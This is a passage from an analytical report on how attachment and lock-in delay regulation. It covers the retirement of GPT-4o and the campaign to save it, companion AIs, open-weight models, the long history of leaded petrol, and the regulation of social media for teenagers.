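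OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work, particularly creative work, and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". Money may have played a part, but the evidence is thin. Wu cites an estimate that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o. Nobody could have grown attached to the model by then, so the increase reflects demand for a new model and isn't evidence that attachment brought in revenue.

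OpenAI restored GPT-4o, but in late September it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. This let OpenAI change what companion users received without affecting most people's work.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after giving two weeks' notice on 29 January. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. It had also made its newer models friendlier and given users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could keep the model in their custom chatbots until 3 April, and old conversations continued on newer models by default.

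The 0.1% figure makes attachment to GPT-4o look rarer than it was. If OpenAI counted all of ChatGPT's users, most of the people it counted could not choose GPT-4o because they did not pay. Even 0.1% of the 800 million users that Fraser and colleagues cite is 800,000 people.

### What the protesters wrote

Several researchers have used the protests to study attachment. The earliest and most quoted claim about regulation comes from *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025), which sorted 150 posts from 8 and 9 August 2025 by subject. Attachment to GPT-4o was the main subject of 78% of the 74 Japanese posts and 38% of the 76 English ones. Many English posts were jokes or memes that fitted no category, but the gap is still large without the unclassified posts, at 91% and 56%.

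Naito attributes the gap to culture, on the theory that Japanese people define themselves more through their relationships. It could equally reflect who posts on X in each language, since more than 90% of the sample came from X. Naito was the only human coder, with GPT-5 as the second coder. Naito also found the posts by searching for words such as "4o", which would mostly find people with strong feelings about the model. The percentages therefore describe the first reactions of people who chose to post, and can't be used to estimate how many Japanese or English-speaking users were attached.

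Lai studied 1,482 English posts written by only 381 accounts over nine days and found less attachment. About 27% of the posts expressed a bond with GPT-4o, 13% described dependence on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. Among posts that described the loss of choice with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of posts that described it more mildly or not at all. Grief was about equally common in both groups. Lai infers that taking away the choice turned private losses into a campaign. That is plausible, but the "forced" group had only 31 posts, and a person who writes "forced" is already close to making a claim about rights.

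Wu's collection is far larger, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, about ten each, so what looked like a mass movement was the work of a few thousand people. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship and 29% mentioned users' rights. A smaller model in the GPT-4o family coded the posts, and Wu has so far checked only part of its coding.

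It is doubtful that the protesters were defending a better companion. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini on the same 14 scripted emotional conversations, running each conversation five times per model. An automated judge scored them almost equally on empathy, at 8.7 and 8.8 out of 10. GPT-5-mini was better at noticing a crisis (9.2 against 8.4) and slightly worse at avoiding risky advice (9.3 against 9.7). When a minor began to disclose self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for noticing the danger, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8.

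GPT-5-mini was one of the smaller models of its generation, and most #keep4o campaigners were probably comparing GPT-4o with a larger one. An automated judge may also miss what they experienced as warmth. Still, the result suggests that users may fight hardest to keep a version that protects them less well, because they can feel a change of tone in every reply but most of them never see how the chatbot handles a crisis.

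### A delay of six months

Naito concludes that attachment shortens the period in which companies and regulators can still control a chatbot's behaviour. The 150 posts could not test this, because Naito stopped collecting after 48 hours and was studying a company's product update, which no regulator had ordered. OpenAI's later retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, 190 days after first removing it, is a better test. According to Wu, posting was highest around the retirement and then declined. Small (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that more than 21,000 people signed a petition, but OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

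Attachment delayed GPT-4o's withdrawal and made it more painful, but did not prevent it. By February, withdrawing the model had become easier for OpenAI. The company had moved most people to newer models by changing the default and had put GPT-4o behind a paywall, so fewer people were left to object. The newer models could also imitate some of GPT-4o's warmth. Keeping GPT-4o had become a legal risk too because, as Small notes, several wrongful-death lawsuits named the model. OpenAI did not give the lawsuits as a reason, and outsiders cannot tell how much they influenced the decision.

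It was also a fairly easy test, because OpenAI replaced one model with another and users were free to become attached to the new one. A government that tried to end companionship in ChatGPT would face more opposition, though this case doesn't show how much more.

When China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, at least two large platforms removed the companions that users had built. 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover vanished this summer", 2026), a Chinese magazine report, describes a restaurant owner in Shandong who told her companion that she was on her way home to cook beef stew for the two of them. She received a system notice that the companion no longer existed. The rules ban virtual partners for minors and forbid services from inducing emotional dependence, but these platforms removed adults' companions too. Users complained together, and some sued.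 A month later, the platforms had not responded publicly.

Attachment did not stop the removal there either. But the restaurant owner thought it was pointless to fight a big platform, and users in a democracy might have more success appealing to their representatives.

Organised interests can turn attachment or revenue into political power. So far users are the weaker group, with one hashtag and a petition, while the industry has more money. Leading the Future, a campaign group for pro-AI candidates in the 2026 American elections, spent tens of millions of dollars (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had promised it $50 million, but he reportedly withdrew his support after a backlash. The group opposed AI regulation in general and limits on data centres, so its spending is only indirect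 evidence of a lobby for AI companions. Such lobbies usually take years to build, and Leading the Future was about a year old.

### After the loss

Nobody has followed a representative group of GPT-4o's users to see how they fared. The closest evidence is a later paper by De Freitas and colleagues, which Boles describes. They compared 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after the two changes. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Among posts that expressed the loss of a relationship, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT one also used words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". Such words are not diagnoses, and De Freitas expects Reddit's heavy users to react more strongly than the average person.

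Some people discovered how dependent they were only when the model disappeared. "I am not blind. I see that I am," one user told interviewers for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), before describing the shock of August 2025. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) warns that a sudden loss could contribute to suicide, particularly where a companion had taken on a therapeutic role, but does not document a case.

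Many users tried to get their companions back. Some had already moved to Claude after the first removal. Others built their own versions of GPT-4o, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. They could do this because OpenAI kept selling the model to software developers after removing it from ChatGPT. Developers will also lose access on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

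Other users were trying to cut back. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* describes a 45-year-old single mother who considered herself married to a companion on ChatGPT and was working with a human therapist to reduce her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight.

These are the people journalists could find. Those who moved to the new model without much concern, probably the majority, left little record. Some people were still campaigning in October 2026, eight months after the retirement.

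Companies could make such losses easier to bear. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of five Reddit communities, found that users' reactions depended partly on how final they thought the loss was and who had caused it. No major platform had designed an ending for its companions. OpenAI has at least given longer notice since then. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it gave users 30 days' notice before removing GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT and 90 days' notice before removing o3.

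### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because the model ran only on computers that OpenAI or its partners controlled. Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run the models. The developer of an open-weight model can stop distributing it and publish a safer version, but can't alter or delete the copies people already have. The developer usually doesn't know who has those copies, so it can't contact them the way a carmaker contacts owners about a recall.

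The strongest obstacle to withdrawing a model is that it stays available permanently once people can download it. This obstacle exists from the day of release, before anyone has had time to become attached. People can also retrain a downloaded model to be warmer or to drop its safeguards. Wide use is easier to limit, because large models need expensive hardware and most people reach them through an app or a hosting company, both of which a government can regulate. A ban would then leave a smaller group of determined users with private copies, who may be the most attached and the hardest to help if something goes wrong.

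Better open-weight models have made this problem more pressing. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that reportedly matched leading American ones. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) describes the argument that followed, in which Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the open approach a risk that makes AI "ungovernable". OpenAI has a commercial interest in that view because it sells access to closed models, but Ball is right insofar as a developer cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

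Some of GPT-4o's admirers want the model to be permanently available. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 on the campaign to save the model, describes a proposal that a supporter published on 7 October. It asks OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights as an archive, without the training data or methods. Users would then no longer fear that a company might take their companion away again, but OpenAI could no longer withdraw the model if researchers later found a serious fault in it.

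## Why did leaded petrol stay on sale for decades after the first warnings?

The makers of leaded petrol withdrew it from sale in May 1925, when it made up little more than 1% of American petrol and carmakers had not yet designed engines around it. Scientists had been warning about it since 1922. It was back on sale a year later, and American drivers could buy it until the end of 1995. Collingridge counted lead in petrol among the effects of the car that nobody could have foreseen in 1908. But several people had foreseen the danger by 1925, so ignorance can't fully explain why sales continued for about seventy more years.

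### A cheap cure for engine knock

Knock, the rattle of an engine whose fuel burns too abruptly, kept carmakers from building engines that compressed their fuel harder and so got more power from each gallon. Thomas Midgley began looking for a cure in 1916 under Charles Kettering, soon to be head of research at General Motors. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, dates their discovery to 9 December 1921, when a few grams per gallon of tetraethyl lead, a liquid compound of lead, stopped the knock in a test engine. Treating a gallon of petrol cost a penny.

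Midgley told chemists in April 1925 that no other known material could do the same job as tetraethyl lead, although he knew of several. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (Kovarik, 1994) draws on company papers that became public in 1991. They show that Midgley had driven a high-compression car from Dayton to Indianapolis in October 1921 on petrol mixed with 30% alcohol, and that he and Kettering had patented a blend of petrol and benzene.

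These alternatives had drawbacks. A 1919 study by the chemical company DuPont estimated that replacing all American petrol with alcohol would take 50 to 60% of the country's grain and sugar crops, so a 20% blend would have needed over a tenth. Prohibition made alcohol hard to obtain even for experiments. Lead was cheaper and needed no farmland, and Midgley calculated in 1923 that it could earn $36 million a year.

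The first warnings about leaded petrol came before it went on sale on 1 February 1923. In October 1922, the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger at street level on busy roads (Rosner and Markowitz, *A 'Gift of God'?*, 1985). A director there opposed running experiments, saying that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. When the Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked DuPont about public health, Midgley replied that the company had given the question "very serious consideration" but had no experimental data.

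### Deaths at the refinery

In late October 1924, five of the 49 workers making tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within days, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other symptoms. Counts of the dead vary, but Kovarik puts the total for all the plants that made the additive at 19 or more. New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned leaded petrol.

The workers had handled the concentrated additive, so their deaths did not show what diluted lead from exhaust pipes would do to people in the street. The federal Bureau of Mines was studying that question with animals, but General Motors was paying for the work. General Motors and Standard Oil had set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive, and by the autumn of 1924 the contract gave Ethyl the right to approve anything the bureau published. The day after the fifth death, the bureau announced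 that the danger to the public was "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial poisons, was among the critics who pointed out that the bureau had kept the animals' cages well ventilated, so lead dust could not build up.

Ethyl suspended sales on 5 May 1925, and on 20 May the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, brought the two sides together at a conference in Washington. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), a word-for-word record, shows that Cumming began by admitting that no federal law would let him stop the sale of leaded petrol even if it proved harmful.

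### One day in Washington

Doctors already knew that lead accumulates in the body and does damage before anyone notices symptoms, and the critics based their case on this. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, estimated from measurements of exhaust gas that a person on a busy New York street could breathe in half a milligram of lead in ten hours. He said one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that if all American petrol contained the additive, cars would scatter 50,000 tons of lead a year. Hamilton asked how anyone could control a hazard spread over the whole country, and urged the chemists to find a substitute.

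Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called tetraethyl lead an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum, and said that only proof, not fears, should stop it. Robert Kehoe, a physiologist whom General Motors had hired the year before, promised that Ethyl would stop selling leaded petrol as soon as anyone showed "an actual hazard" to the public. M. Touart, a doctor who had treated the refinery workers, considered the petrol under suspicion and wanted Ethyl to keep it off the market until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous.

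David Edsall, a dean at Harvard, described the Collingridge dilemma 55 years before Collingridge did. He said there was certainly a hazard, but the only way to learn its size was to observe many people living where leaded petrol was in general use. A Pennsylvania health official used the same point to argue against a halt to sales, saying that a committee could not study a product that nobody was selling. Haven Emerson, a public health professor, answered that the investigators could supply leaded petrol to selected garages for tests without putting it back on sale everywhere.

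The first draft of the conference's resolution called for sales to stop until a committee had reported. Ethyl's representatives objected that this sounded like a threat. The final version instead praised the company for voluntarily suspending sales and called for a publicly funded investigation by seven experts.

The seven investigators had about seven months to examine 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers in two Ohio cities, some of whom had used leaded petrol for two years. They found that some of the men had stored a little lead, but none was clearly poisoned. *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926), which Edsall also signed, concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban.

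The committee also warned that its study was small and short, and that wider use might eventually cause "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". It urged the government to ask Congress for money to continue the research. The Public Health Service never did this research. Kehoe advised that the industry should pay for it instead, and he carried it out himself.

### Kehoe's rule

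*Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) follows the historian Alan Loeb in tracing forty years of inaction to the promise that Kehoe made at the conference. This generous-sounding promise meant that sales would continue while critics looked for proof. Ethyl would keep its profits until somebody proved that lead was harmful, and the public would bear any damage in the meantime.

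Kehoe then became the main source of such proof. He was Ethyl's medical director and also ran the University of Cincinnati's Kettering Laboratory, which the lead industry had built and equipped. The university paid him a dollar a year, and the industry paid the rest of his salary. In 1966 he told the Senate that his laboratory had done most of the research on lead in the general population, with money from the makers and distributors of lead additives. Collingridge later used Kehoe's dominance as an example of expert dogmatism.

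At the 1925 conference, Kehoe reported finding about as much lead in the excreta of ten men from Columbus, Ohio, where nobody sold leaded petrol, as in those of exposed men. Edsall and Aub thought the test must be faulty, because their own group seldom found lead in healthy people. Howard Haggard, Henderson's colleague at Yale, thought the men must have absorbed lead from somewhere. Kehoe came to regard the lead as natural. His central argument was that humans had always carried lead, that the body excreted as much as it took in, and that lead did no harm below a threshold.

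To find the level at which lead became harmful, Kehoe had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of it for months or years. He set the threshold at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children. American health officials now investigate a child's exposure at 3.5. Kehoe's thresholds were roughly the levels at which a doctor could see symptoms, so anyone below them counted as healthy. His comparison groups didn't help him find subtler damage, because everyone in them had already absorbed lead.

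Industry money does not make a finding false, and some of Kehoe's work improved safety in the plants, but nobody else had the funds to check his findings. Industry dominates chatbot research less so far, since OpenAI took part in only one of the three trials published in 2025.

### Patterson and Needleman

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, but lead from the air, his equipment and even his hair kept contaminating his samples. He built an unusually clean laboratory to keep it out. With reliable measurements, he could estimate how much lead people would carry without industry. In a 1965 paper, he calculated that Americans had about 100 times that natural amount in their bodies, which meant that Kehoe had been wrong to treat typical levels as natural.

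Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper before publication. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended printing the paper so that others could demolish it. Both testified at the same Senate hearings in 1966, where Patterson attacked health agencies for letting the industry help decide whether its product was safe. Patterson lost research funding, and oil industry figures on his university's board pressed for his dismissal. But he had shown only that people were contaminated with lead, and he inferred that it was hurting them with little direct evidence.

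Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, published a study of lead exposure in schoolchildren in 1979. Blood shows only recent exposure to lead, but teeth store it for years, so he collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 children in two towns near Boston. He compared 58 children whose teeth held a lot of lead with 100 whose teeth held little. None had been diagnosed with lead poisoning. After he adjusted for differences between their families, the high-lead children scored about four points lower on IQ tests. Teachers, who did not know the lead results, rated children with more lead in their teeth as more distractible and disorganised.

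Needleman's study was observational, so it couldn't rule out every other difference between the two groups of children. In 1991 two psychologists who had worked for companies in a lead lawsuit accused him of misconduct. University and federal inquiries cleared him but found errors in his work. Stronger evidence came from other researchers, who followed children from birth in several countries. A 2005 analysis that pooled 1,333 of these children found IQ losses even below 10 micrograms per decilitre, an eighth of Kehoe's threshold for adults.

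### What anyone could have proved in 1925

Nobody could have shown in 1925 that exhaust fumes lower children's intelligence. Chemists could not agree whether ordinary people had any lead in their bodies. A doctor cannot see a loss of four IQ points by examining one child, and a researcher needs about 200 children in each group to detect it reliably. The seven experts studied 252 adults, none of whom had used leaded petrol for more than about two years. There was little exposure to study, because Ethyl had sold about 300 million gallons in 27 months, while Americans were burning about 12 billion gallons of petrol a year.

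Missing knowledge therefore partly explains the 1926 decision, but some of that ignorance came from the industry. Kovarik notes that the committee's estimate of lead in street air relied on an Ethyl test in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. An engine can't keep storing lead at that rate indefinitely.

Ignorance is a much weaker explanation for the following forty years. In 1943 two Boston researchers, Randolph Byers and Elizabeth Lord, reported that 19 of 20 children who had apparently recovered from lead poisoning were failing at school. The publicly funded research the committee asked for could have followed up this finding, and might have found damage at lower doses decades before Needleman did.

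The two sides at the conference disagreed mainly about who had the burden of proof. Both accepted that lead was a poison, and neither could show what small doses did over a lifetime. Touart's rule would have kept leaded petrol off the market until it was shown to be safe, but sales resumed under Kehoe's rule, which required proof of harm before a ban.

Touart's rule has a serious flaw. Nobody can conclusively prove that a substance is harmless, so a government that applied the rule to everything would allow very little. Substitutes can do harm too. McGarity, in *MTBE*, describes how an additive that American refiners later used in place of lead leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater. Benzene, one of the alternatives to lead in the 1920s, causes leukaemia.

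But the case for caution in 1925 did not depend on such a strict rule. Lead was a known cumulative poison, its use in petrol would expose everybody, and there were other ways to stop engine knock. Ethyl had already stopped selling the additive, so a longer halt would have inconvenienced few drivers. Emerson's plan for tests in selected garages would have caused little more disruption. The tests would not have revealed the harm to children, but the plan would have kept sales low while they were under way.

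### A rule to protect exhaust pipes

By the 1960s nearly all American petrol contained lead, and refineries and engines were built around it. The US government began to reverse this in 1970. As Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* explains, the Clean Air Act of that year let the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control or ban a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare", a power Cumming had lacked.

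The EPA's first effective rule was meant to protect catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gas but stop working when lead coats them. It required larger filling stations to sell an unleaded grade from July 1974, because carmakers planned to fit converters to meet the act's limits on other pollutants. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now needed petrol without the additive it had invented. A federal appeals court observed in a 1974 judgment, published by Justia, that making petrol without lead was "neither difficult nor very expensive".

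In 1973 the EPA also issued a rule to protect health by cutting the lead in petrol in stages. Ethyl, DuPont and others sued. In January 1975 a panel of three D.C. Circuit judges sided with them in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), because the EPA had not proved that lead from cars caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population. This standard was close to Kehoe's rule. The full court reversed the decision in March 1976 by five votes to four. It held in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) that the EPA could act on a significant risk, and that regulation "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". According to Kovarik, none of the lawyers knew about the controversy of the 1920s.

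The phase-down then produced evidence that nobody could have gathered beforehand. A national health survey happened to be taking blood samples between 1976 and 1980, and Joseph Annest and colleagues found that average blood lead fell by 37% over those years, from about 15 to 9 micrograms per decilitre. It fell in step with the amount of lead in petrol, although Kehoe had maintained that most of the lead in people's bodies came from food and drink.

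EDF (2011), an environmental group that campaigned against leaded petrol, says that the industry tried to reverse the phase-down in 1978, 1982 and 1985. By the last attempt, the economic evidence had come to favour the phase-down. Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, estimated for the EPA that cutting lead by about 90% would cost refiners roughly $600 million in 1986 and bring benefits of over $7 billion. Most of those benefits came from lower blood pressure in adults, an estimate based on new and disputed research. Without them, the benefits still exceeded the costs by about $1.3 billion, largely because drivers would spend less on repairing spark plugs and exhaust systems corroded by lead.

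In March 1985, after sixty years of leaded petrol, the EPA (1985) cut the limit on lead in petrol from 1.10 grams per gallon to 0.10, effective the following January. Wilson (1985) reported in *EPA's Lead Phasedown Action* that the agency expected this to spare 172,000 children from harm in 1986. The EPA did not ban lead completely, partly because lead protected the valves of older engines. But those engines needed only 0.04 to 0.07 grams per gallon, less than a tenth of what leaded petrol had contained, according to EPA findings summarised by the GAO, the auditor of the US Congress. Congress banned the remaining leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1 January 1996.

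### The last filling stations

Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021, nearly a century after the discovery in Dayton. Many small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded fuel.

The United Nations Environment Programme credits the worldwide phase-out with preventing more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. That figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from a 2011 study that extrapolated from a few countries. In 2022 Michael McFarland and colleagues used blood surveys, and records of petrol use for the years before those surveys began, to estimate the harm to Americans. They concluded that about 170 million people alive in 2015 had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood as young children, and that lead had lowered the population's IQ by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 per person. Among people born in the late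 1960s, four decades after the Washington conference, the loss was almost six points per person.

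## Did regulation of social media come too late?

Facebook opened to students at Harvard in February 2004. Almost 22 years later, on 10 December 2025, Australia became the first country to bar children under 16 from holding accounts on Facebook and nine other large platforms. The law had little effect in its first months. Campaigners who want early restrictions on AI companions often cite social media as the technology that governments regulated too late. The delay did make regulation harder, mainly because teenagers are reluctant to leave a platform while their friends stay on it. But researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers, so nobody can estimate the harm caused by the delay as McFarland and colleagues did for lead.

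### Two early laws and a long gap

The US Congress passed two important laws before any of today's large social media platforms existed. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. Most platforms responded by setting a minimum age of 13 and asking new users for their date of birth. A general-audience platform broke the law only if it actually knew a user was under 13, so it had good reason not to check. Edward Markey, who helped write the law, had wanted to protect children up to 16.

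Neither law came late, but both proved hard to change. Congress did not narrow the 1996 law until 2018, and then only for sex trafficking. Children have also grown used to the age of 13. *Early days, early insights* (2026), a survey by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that children on average considered 13.6 the right age for a social media account, while their parents preferred about 15. One risk of legislating early is that rules, like technologies, can become entrenched.

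Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over in September 2006, and Instagram launched in 2010. By 2011, according to the Pew Research Center, 80% of American teenagers who went online used social media. That year the American Academy of Pediatrics warned doctors about "Facebook depression", though it had little evidence. In 2017 the psychologist Jean Twenge brought the worry to a wide audience. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked company research in which some teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies.

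In 2023 the US Surgeon General's office concluded that there was too little evidence to tell whether social media was safe enough for children (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*). M. Touart made much the same argument against leaded petrol in 1925. By 2023, however, using social media had been the norm among teenagers for over a decade.

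American states then began to pass laws that raised minimum ages, required parental consent or restricted features that keep children online, such as autoplay and endless scrolling, as Bernstein describes in *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media*. Technology companies challenged many of these laws in court. In September 2026 California's governor signed a law banning platforms from using addictive features on under-16s, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). In June 2026 Britain announced plans for a restriction like Australia's, and France's National Assembly has passed a bill with an age limit of 15.

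At about the same time, in March 2026, two American juries found against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. A jury in New Mexico ordered it to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their products since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. Her lawyers avoided section 230 by suing over the platforms' design rather than anything users had posted. Meta disputed both verdicts. Even the larger sum is less than a day of Meta's revenue, but thousands of other plaintiffs had brought similar claims.

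### People who joined and people who left

Some of the strongest evidence that social media can damage mental health comes from Facebook's first years. Facebook opened to one group of colleges after another between 2004 and 2006, and students needed a college email address to join. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) combined the opening dates with a national survey of students' health. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change over the same months at colleges still waiting for it. If distress rose by 5 points at colleges with Facebook and by 3 at those without it, for example, this method would attribute 2 points to Facebook.

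Braghieri and his co-authors found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. A shift this small is hard to notice in one person but can matter across a population. If mental health follows a bell curve and every student moves by the same amount, the share below the line that used to mark off the worst 10% rises to 11.6%. They also found signs that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with others. The Facebook they studied had no smartphone app and, for most of the period, no news feed, so their estimate may be too low or too high for later platforms.

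The study came out in 2022, but its survey data ended in 2008. A researcher with access to the data could have done much the same analysis then, when Instagram did not exist and few teenagers had smartphones. For social media, therefore, the knowledge that Collingridge described as missing was missing partly because researchers had not looked for it. Regulators could have learned something about harm while the technology was still fairly easy to change.

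Later experiments paid people to leave social media. In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and the median answer was about $100. They then took roughly 1,700 people who would accept less than $102 and paid a randomly chosen group of them $102 to deactivate. Those who left gained about an hour a day, knew less about the news and were 0.09 standard deviations happier at the end of the four weeks. Many continued to use Facebook less after the payments stopped.

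A much larger experiment, published in 2025, covered about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users before the 2020 American election. People who left Facebook for six weeks reported an emotional state 0.06 standard deviations better than people who left for only one week. The gain for Instagram was 0.04. Participants in both experiments knew whether they had left, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

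The results consistently show that social media makes the average adult slightly less happy. But the participants were college students or other adults, whereas the Australian law applies to children under 16. Young adolescents may be more sensitive to what their peers think of them, which could make the harm larger. They may also depend more on social media to see their friends, in which case losing it could hurt them more.

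### The case for doubt

In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski made the best-known case against alarm, using data on more than 350,000 British and American adolescents from three surveys. Researchers can analyse such data in thousands of reasonable ways, depending on which questions they count as measuring wellbeing and which differences between families they adjust for, and they may be tempted to report the most striking result. Orben and Przybylski therefore ran the whole range of analyses. They found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' wellbeing, and that regularly eating potatoes had almost as strong a negative link with wellbeing.

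Twenge, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and their colleagues replied that this figure combined social media with television and games, and girls with boys. In the same surveys, they found a correlation of about 0.2 between girls' social media use and poor mental health. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation explained, which is about 4%, ten times the original figure.

Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist, objects that such correlations do not show whether social media use or poor mental health came first. In a 2024 review of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, she wrote that studies following adolescents over time had mostly found no effects, or small and mixed ones, and that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more. Later research has not removed this doubt. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston,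 Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that even reviews of the existing reviews have found only small associations. *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media* (Lim, Cheng and Lim, 2026) concludes that risk depends more on the content and the young person's vulnerability than on hours of use.

Odgers is right that surveys can't establish the cause, and the experiments on adults only partly answer her. Most of this research also has another weakness, which could hide harm. Suppose a school class organises its social life on Snapchat. Pupils without accounts miss the invitations, while pupils with accounts lose sleep over them. If both groups are equally unhappy, a survey comparing them will find no difference, even though the whole class would be happier without Snapchat. Experiments that pay one person to leave have the same problem, because that person's friends are still on the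 platform. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin largely avoided this problem by comparing whole colleges.

### The collective trap

Leonardo Bursztyn and three other economists tried to measure this hidden cost in a 2023 working paper, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers might carry out their choices.

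The researchers first asked how much each student would need to be paid to leave the platform while other students stayed. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. Then they asked about everyone at the student's college, including the student, leaving together. On average, TikTok users would pay $28 for this to happen, and Instagram users would pay $10.

Suppose 100 average TikTok users attend the same college. If one student left TikTok for four weeks while the others stayed, that student would be $59 worse off than now, so nobody leaves. If all 100 left together, each would be $28 better off than now. Being without TikTok is therefore $87 worse for a student when everyone else has it than when nobody does. An economist who measured only the loss from leaving alone would conclude that TikTok is worth $5,900 to these students over the four weeks, but together they would pay $2,800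 for all of them to leave.

The economists called this a collective trap. It resembles the lock-in that Arthur described, where people stay with a product because others have chosen it, but here people would prefer that the product did not exist. Sunstein, a law professor, calls such goods "Barbies" in *Norms Can Be More Powerful Than Law*. The economists estimated that 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users would be better off if the platform did not exist.

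The $59 is probably more reliable than the $28. Students know what it is like to be offline while their friends are online, for instance after losing a phone, but few have seen a whole college give up TikTok. They may imagine that their friends would meet in person, when everyone would move to another app. The averages also hide many students who like the platforms and would lose from a ban.

Still, the trap is a reason for government to act even without proof of damage to mental health. If most users want to leave together but can't coordinate, a law can do it for them. But the law has to remove nearly everyone. If it removes only a few, they are left out just as if they had quit alone, and the others gain nothing.

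### Australia's first year

The Australian law requires ten platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram, to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts. A company that fails to do so can be fined up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty, and children can still view content that doesn't require a login. Messaging services and online games are exempt.

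eSafety surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and again about three months later. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used one in the past four weeks, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, as one would expect when most of them were still using social media.

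Barnes and colleagues followed 408 adolescents over the same period. Daily social media use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. To test whether the law had caused the difference, the researchers compared people just under 16 with people just over 16, who should otherwise be much alike. They found no clear gap at the age limit.

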